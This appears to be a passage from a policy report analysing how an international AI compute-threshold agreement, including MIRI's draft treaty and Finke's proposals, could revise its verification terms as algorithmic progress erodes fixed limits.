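A lower threshold is also harder to verify. In the earlier example, inspectors could not account for 300,000 chip-hours, far fewer than the 6.9 million needed for a run at the threshold. After three years at g = 3, the same capability takes only about 257,000 chip-hours. If the parties lowered the threshold 27-fold to keep up, the hours unaccounted for would be enough for a prohibited run, even though inspectors were measuring as accurately as before. The parties would therefore have to tighten the accounting as well as lower the threshold. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and network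 taps to suit the early years of an agreement best because both leave some computation unexplained.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60

Researchers estimate g indirectly, by comparing models that reached similar results with different amounts of computation at different times. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the required computation halves every six to eight months.

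*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a year of algorithmic progress raises capability as much as multiplying computation by about 6. The study puts many models on one scale of capability, using their results on standard tests. At constant computation, capability rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units, so a year of progress was equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168). Other versions of the calculation gave results from no progress to 50-fold. When the study included only models with the best algorithms of their time, its central estimate rose to 9.

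The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to prohibit large training runs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate is based on a line fitted to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least computation for their capability, and it includes the improvements developers make after pre-training.

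These choices explain much of the gap between 3 and 60. MIRI measured a later period, included more kinds of improvement, and tracked the most efficient models. It also measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that has already been demonstrated. This is the rate that matters for a threshold meant to keep a known capability out of reach.

But MIRI's figure may be too high. Newer models may score well partly because developers tuned them to popular tests, or because the training data included test questions. Reasoning models also use extra computation at inference, which a comparison of training runs doesn't count. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, criticised the estimate but agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

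Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past innovations in small experiments and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for a decade. Most of the difference came from innovations that help more as runs get larger. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. A later version of the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain and concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed.

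If that is right, using a single value of g overstates how quickly small, exempt clusters become dangerous. The finding is extrapolated from small experiments to training runs millions of times larger. It also covers only pre-training, so later stages of training could still bring rapid gains.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, and that better training data may explain most of the progress. The evidence supports planning for a fall of more than threefold a year at the frontier. It does not establish a 60-fold fall, but a government worried about a dangerous model could reasonably refuse to rely on a threshold that would fail if that estimate were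 correct.

### Restricting research to slow the drift

Governments could also try to lower g. Barnett argues that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would require some limits on AI research. If such limits reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a fixed threshold would drift about 3.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold, and would take about 20 months to drift twofold.

A cap on training runs might by itself slow algorithmic progress. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the scaling experiments, suggests that growth in computation may have driven much of what looks like algorithmic progress. If so, developers who could not build larger models would gain less from new designs. But they would also have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, so the net effect is uncertain.

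Research restrictions are harder to verify than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, since relatively few people can advance the frontier and others would notice if these researchers disappeared into a secret programme. But a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too.

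AI systems that do research themselves would weaken these restrictions and could raise g. Early signs suggest that AI is speeding up software work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This measures programming on one product, so it is weak evidence of faster algorithmic progress. But if AI systems came to do most of the research, interviews with human researchers would miss much of it.

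### Reasons to loosen terms

Some changes would let governments relax verification. An early agreement might need inspectors in every large data centre, because more discreet methods are not ready. If chips could later prove their location securely, they might reveal only which region they were in, and inspectors could visit less often. A small security processor beside each AI chip could also check the chip's work and report only whether it complied with the agreement. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one or two years to develop, plus a year to produce and fit to existing chips.

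Chips that could run models but not train them would help even more, since their owners could use them with little monitoring. Designers would have to make training on these chips impractical even for a government, which Scher and Thiergart warn may be impossible.

Governments might also learn that some large models are safe. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system will not cause serious harm in its intended use. If inspectors could verify that the developer had followed it, the parties could allow a training run above the threshold. The parties could also relax the terms if defences improved, for example by permitting models with a given level of hacking ability if stronger computer security made that ability less dangerous.

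Baker and colleagues think the role of verification is to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They do not expect it to block any fixed capability permanently, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. On that view, a limit could be useful even if it had to be loosened later. A government that considers certain models impossible to defend against would want the limit tightened instead, so two parties could respond to the same technical progress by asking for opposite revisions.

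### Do compute thresholds track risk?

Some critics doubt that computation is the right thing to limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern that may not hold. Capability is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

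Scholefield and colleagues found that the training compute thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. The proposals differ partly because some would only require oversight of training above the threshold, while others would prohibit it.

Thresholds based on training computation also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and as runs grow, that threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Regulators who want to watch only the leading developers should therefore raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. But algorithmic progress makes models below the existing threshold more capable, so regulators who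 want to control a particular capability should lower it.

The main defence of computation thresholds is that they work as an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve closer examination, an argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. Regulators can measure computation before training starts, but they have no standard measure for the quality of data or algorithms. Heim and Koessler accept that the thresholds will go out of date and suggest revising them as often as every couple of months.

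This reply is convincing for an agreement that requires testing. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. It is less convincing for a prohibition, under which the same mistake stops developers from building a useful model. Both kinds of agreement would fail if developers could train dangerous models below the threshold, and that becomes more likely every year that the threshold stays the same.

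Limiting dangerous capabilities directly would avoid some of these problems, but it would depend on tests that are still immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use and that no untested model existed elsewhere, so they would still need to know where the chips were and what they had been running.

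## Proposals for revising verification terms in an AI training agreement

Researchers have drafted rules for changing the limits in an AI training agreement, although governments have not agreed on any limits. The drafts differ most in what happens to a limit if the parties fail to agree.

### Where diplomacy stands

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held talks on AI in September 2026 while Donald Trump publicly rejected guardrails. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI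 tensions*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue before the next summit as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Neither government would have to admit an inspector to achieve any of these aims.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds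 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

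Neither government appears to have accepted verification of AI training. The incident channel may let officials ask about a suspicious event, but it gives them no right to check the answer.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and they describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

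| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute some developers had already used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

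The draft also requires governments to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴, so their owner could not easily reach the prohibited level.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to thresholds, definitions and verification methods. The Council would decide only by consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

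The draft allows faster changes in emergencies. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of exempt clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The parties would review the agreement every three years. A government could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its AI chips before leaving.

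### If Washington and Beijing disagree

Suppose that algorithmic progress triples what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. One year after signature, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ at the start. The head of the technical body cuts the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³, but one of the two governments refuses to approve the cut, so the limit returns to 10²⁴ after 30 days. Better algorithms continue to weaken it. The temporary cut delays a developer's planned run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP by a month.

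Scher and colleagues describe the veto and the threefold rate of progress, which together imply that a deadlock over the threshold favours the government that wants to train more. The 30-day power can provide time for negotiation, but it cannot keep a limit tight if either Council member objects.

The approval rule reduces the damage, because a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP still needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and cannot go ahead if either refuses. A government that loses the argument over the threshold can therefore still block these runs one at a time.

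The lower threshold is the weaker point, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Within about 14 months to four years, depending on the rate of progress, such a run could become as effective as a 10²⁴ FLOP run was at signature. The technical body could lower this threshold in an emergency too, but one veto would restore the old figure.

Scher and colleagues rely on research restrictions to slow this drift. They also expect the technical body to learn about any remaining progress from the medium-sized runs it monitors. Better information would strengthen the case for lowering the threshold, but either government could still reject the change.

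The approval rule also has drawbacks. Either government could use it as leverage. American inspectors, for example, could delay a Chinese medical model until Beijing conceded something unrelated. A developer in France would need permission from Washington and Beijing, although France would have no say over American or Chinese training runs. The Council could admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto.

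Under a stricter provision in the draft, the owner of a group of chips must switch them off if the technical body decides that it cannot verify what they are doing. But a Council member can veto the body's decisions, so it could presumably block an order to switch off its own chips. Exempting these orders from the veto would remove this loophole, but both governments might then refuse to sign the treaty.

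### Finke's conditions for loosening a limit

Finke starts from a similar cap on training and asks when the parties should raise it. Finke judges possible relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit once they are met, by how accurately they reflect the danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily the parties can verify them, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight because the parties would presumably have signed out of fear of a catastrophe.

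A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to verify but is a poor guide to danger. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is a better guide, but the parties may disagree about how much progress is enough. They could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, though someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. They could also wait until governments had created a joint AI project, but if a particular state had to take part, it could keep the limits in place by staying out.

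Finke therefore recommends leaving the choice until later. The cap would apply for the first five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree on these conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

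Because the agreement is meant to end after five years, it would presumably lapse if the parties agreed on nothing. That would favour a government that wanted the limits to end, as the expiry of New START did. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone if unanimity seemed unlikely. A similar rule strengthened the position of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's supporters in 1995, but China and the United States would probably each insist on belonging to any such group.

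Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. The main concern is that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up. Companies have planned to build the largest data centres in as little as 12 months and have completed one frontier facility in about four, so a signatory that had to wait longer to leave might fall behind. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

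MIRI's 12-month period addresses a different danger, that the departing state will start a large training run. Giving up its chips would make such a run much harder, but the rule depends on the departing government's cooperation. North Korea expelled its inspectors days before announcing its exit. A country with 10,000 H100s could also expel inspectors, then finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at the chip speed used in the previous section. Neither notice period would help the other parties much in that case.

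A signatory could still argue for leaving an agreement that had no withdrawal clause. Finke thinks a rival outside the agreement could give a signatory grounds to plead a fundamental change of circumstances. But that plea requires a change the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read these proposals would struggle to claim that such a rival was unforeseen.

### Other designs

Aarne and Petrie, whom Finke cites, propose chips with built-in controls and limits that governments could renegotiate. Each chip would enforce the current rules and accept new ones only if the required governments had signed them digitally. In one version, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt training by withholding its key. Such a system could apply a new threshold without an inspector's visit, but it would also give every key-holder a veto over its rivals'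 computing. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough for remote monitoring are probably two to five years away, and that producing or refitting them would take more time.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management when training exceeds a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. If the threshold were too low, a harmless project would be audited rather than stopped. The treaty would need a rule for cases where American and Chinese institutes disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable, because otherwise training would continue.

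The European Union already has a simplified way to change a compute threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends parts of a law without a new round of legislation. The Commission must keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three months.

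No single member state can veto the EU change, because EU governments had already given common institutions the power to make law and because the threshold triggers duties such as testing and reporting, not a ban. The United States and China have no common legislature. They could copy the objection period, but if either could object alone, the result would be close to MIRI's veto.

| Design | Who can change the limit | Default outcome |
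|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | The old threshold returns, but runs that need approval cannot start |
| Finke's proposal | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | The agreement probably lapses after five years |
| Chips with built-in controls | The governments that hold the keys | The chips keep the old rules, or stop if a required key is missing |
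| Conditional AI safety treaty | Safety institutes can pause a project | Training continues under oversight |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The old threshold stays |

### Technical changes that shift advantage

Finke and Scher and colleagues recognise some of the problems that older agreements have faced. Other parallels are inferences from trade and arms control, and have not been tested in any AI agreement.

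Older treaties suggest that a technical body can revise terms well until a change affects the balance of power. The parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe could not treat a larger Russian tank allowance as a technical matter, and Russia delayed changes to the list of chemical weapons until the others accepted its own additions. A training threshold could divide the United States and China in the same way, even though it looks technical.

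Raising or lowering MIRI's limit on further training of existing models would give one government a reason to use its veto, even though the new limit would apply equally to everyone. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the parties lowered the limit, American companies would lose some of their ability to improve the better models they started with. If they raised it, the American lead might grow.

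An equal cap can also favor the country with better algorithms. If the seven-month American lead comes entirely from algorithms, which improve threefold a year, an American training run at the cap would match a Chinese run that used about 1.9 times as much computation. China might ask for a higher cap, and the United States would object that the same rule had to apply to both countries.

Compensation would be hard to calculate because Washington has no settled view of how large a lead it needs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government with that aim could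 see a loss in almost any change that helped its rival.

New START and the EU's steel regulation offer a partial solution, because both let officials choose a figure within a range that governments approved in advance. The parties to an AI agreement could let the technical body set the prohibition threshold anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. This range would last just over two years at threefold annual progress, which covers most of the period between MIRI's reviews, but less than seven months at 60-fold annual progress.

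The parties would also have to agree on how to measure progress, since estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year. They could choose the tests and the calculation before signing, when neither side knew which result would suit it. Developers might then tune their models to score badly on those tests, so inspectors would need some tests that developers had not seen.

For changes outside the range, the 1996 agreement on conventional forces is probably the better precedent. Russia accepted extra inspections in the same document that loosened its limits. A government that accepted a lower training threshold could likewise receive a concession at the same time, such as approval for a group of medical models.

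### Relief that cannot be reversed

Trade safeguards work because a government can end them. If a country puts a duty on bicycle imports for three years and then lifts it, imports can recover. But a government that suspended a training limit for three months could use the time to build a model, and would still have it after the limit returned.

If that model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring inference to require more intrusive checks. An AI agreement should therefore not copy the trade safeguard for its main limit. An exception that each government could invoke on its own judgment, like the WTO's national security clause, would be even more dangerous.

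Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body would authorise and oversee these exceptions, and either Council member could veto one. This resembles an export licence more than a trade safeguard, because the review comes before the activity.

Suspending inspections could be riskier under an AI training agreement than under a nuclear arms treaty. When the United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the pandemic, neither could have built a much larger arsenal in the first few weeks. A data centre with 10,000 chips, however, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The procedure for disputed sites in the 2015 Iran deal could take 24 days, long enough for eight such runs.

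A pause in inspections could still be reversible if the chips were off. MIRI's draft already requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. Negotiators could apply the same rule during an epidemic, a security alert or a dispute over access, with cameras and power meters confirming that the chips stayed off. Owners would lose income every day, which would give them some reason to end a dispute quickly. They would also have a reason to accuse inspectors of inventing disputes to hurt a competitor, so the parties would need a deadline for settling such complaints.

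### Preparing for the end

Finke recognises the main weakness of a fixed term. If AI developers expect governments not to renew the agreement, they can spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion. Governments might then have to tighten the limits to offset these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known expiry date would also give companies an obvious time to lobby.

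If algorithms kept improving threefold and the computation a dollar buys kept growing 1.3-fold each year, a fixed budget would achieve about 900 times as much after five years. The cap and any restrictions on research would probably slow both trends, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, developers who had prepared by saving money and collecting chips could train far more capable models within weeks of the expiry.

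Finke prefers raising the cap gradually to lifting it all at once, because gradual increases would give governments time to study each new generation of models. MIRI's draft limits stockpiling directly by letting the Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. It also requires the Council's consensus before anyone transfers chip-making equipment, because a government could build up its chip industry as a member and then withdraw.

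Another precaution, suggested by the history of New START and the Iran deal, is to let verification last longer than the limits. New START inspections stopped in 2020, and the legal right to restart them expired with the limits in 2026. The Iran deal instead scheduled some monitoring to continue for 10 years after the limits on centrifuges expired. If an AI agreement ended its training cap after five years but kept its chip register and inspections for another three, each government could at least see how fast the other was expanding. A government could still break the agreement and cut inspectors' access, as Iran did in 2021.

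### Equal treatment and sensitive sites

Military and intelligence agencies own large groups of chips and would not want foreign inspectors to examine them. MIRI's draft therefore allows different verification methods at different facilities, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access at a sensitive site. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement easier to accept, but warn that it could hurt the agreement if other parties saw it as unfair.

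Experience with most-favoured-nation clauses suggests that adding one to answer that complaint would spread the exemption to other parties. If the United States obtained lighter checks for a military data centre, an unconditional clause would let every other party claim the same treatment for a site that it considered sensitive. Inspectors could not easily dispute the claim, because a government could not prove that its work was secret without revealing it.

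A safer clause would let a party claim the lighter physical inspections granted to another party only if it installed the same sensors and accepted the same limits on how its chips communicate. Japan met a comparable condition by building up its own national inspection system, and obtained treatment similar to Euratom's.

The size of lightly inspected sites may matter more than their number. A hundred such sites with 16 H100s each would be little use for a prohibited training run as long as their owners could not link them, but a single site with 10,000 could finish one in three days. The parties could therefore cap the number of chips at any lightly inspected site. Armed forces with larger data centres would have to divide them or accept fuller inspections, and some governments might refuse to do either.

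### A limit that tightens by default

Under the opposite of MIRI's 30-day rule, the threshold would fall automatically unless both governments agreed to hold it steady. The UN procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran reversed the default in this way so that Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return. With this default in an AI agreement, a deadlock would favour the government that wanted tighter limits.

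The table shows what would happen if both of MIRI's main thresholds fell threefold each year, enough to offset threefold algorithmic progress.

| Years after signature | Training prohibited above | Approval needed above | Time 16 H100s take to reach the approval level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 19 hours |
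| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 hours |

By the third year, the owner of one H100 would reach the approval level in just over four days. Scher and colleagues set the original figure high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If the level fell automatically, universities, small companies and individuals would gradually come under inspection, and inspectors would struggle to find them all.

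The schedule could also tighten too quickly. If restrictions on research reduced progress to 1.5-fold a year, thresholds that fell threefold a year would be eight times stricter after three years than the parties had intended. A government could then refuse to correct the mistake unless it received a concession.

These risks might keep governments from signing. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 a year to a government if the threshold keeps its original effect and −1 if the threshold becomes too strict, while staying out is worth 0. If the government saw a 50 per cent chance of the threshold becoming too strict, it would join, since the agreement would be worth 1 on average. At 80 per cent, the average would fall to −0.2 and it would stay out. Making it easier to leave might persuade the government to sign, but would also make the limits less reliable.

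A narrower version looks more practical. The approval threshold could fall automatically on a schedule, down to a fixed minimum, while any change to the prohibition would still need both governments' agreement. If the schedule proved too strict, developers would need approval for more runs but could still carry them out once approved. MIRI's approval rule would need a time limit and published grounds for refusal, because otherwise either government could use the approval requirement to effectively ban those additional runs.

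An automatic rule would also depend on the people who apply it. Under MIRI's draft, the Council appoints the head of the technical body by consensus, so either government could block an appointment and leave the post empty, much as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting the head stay in office until the Council chooses a successor, and by providing for a deputy who could act if the head resigned.
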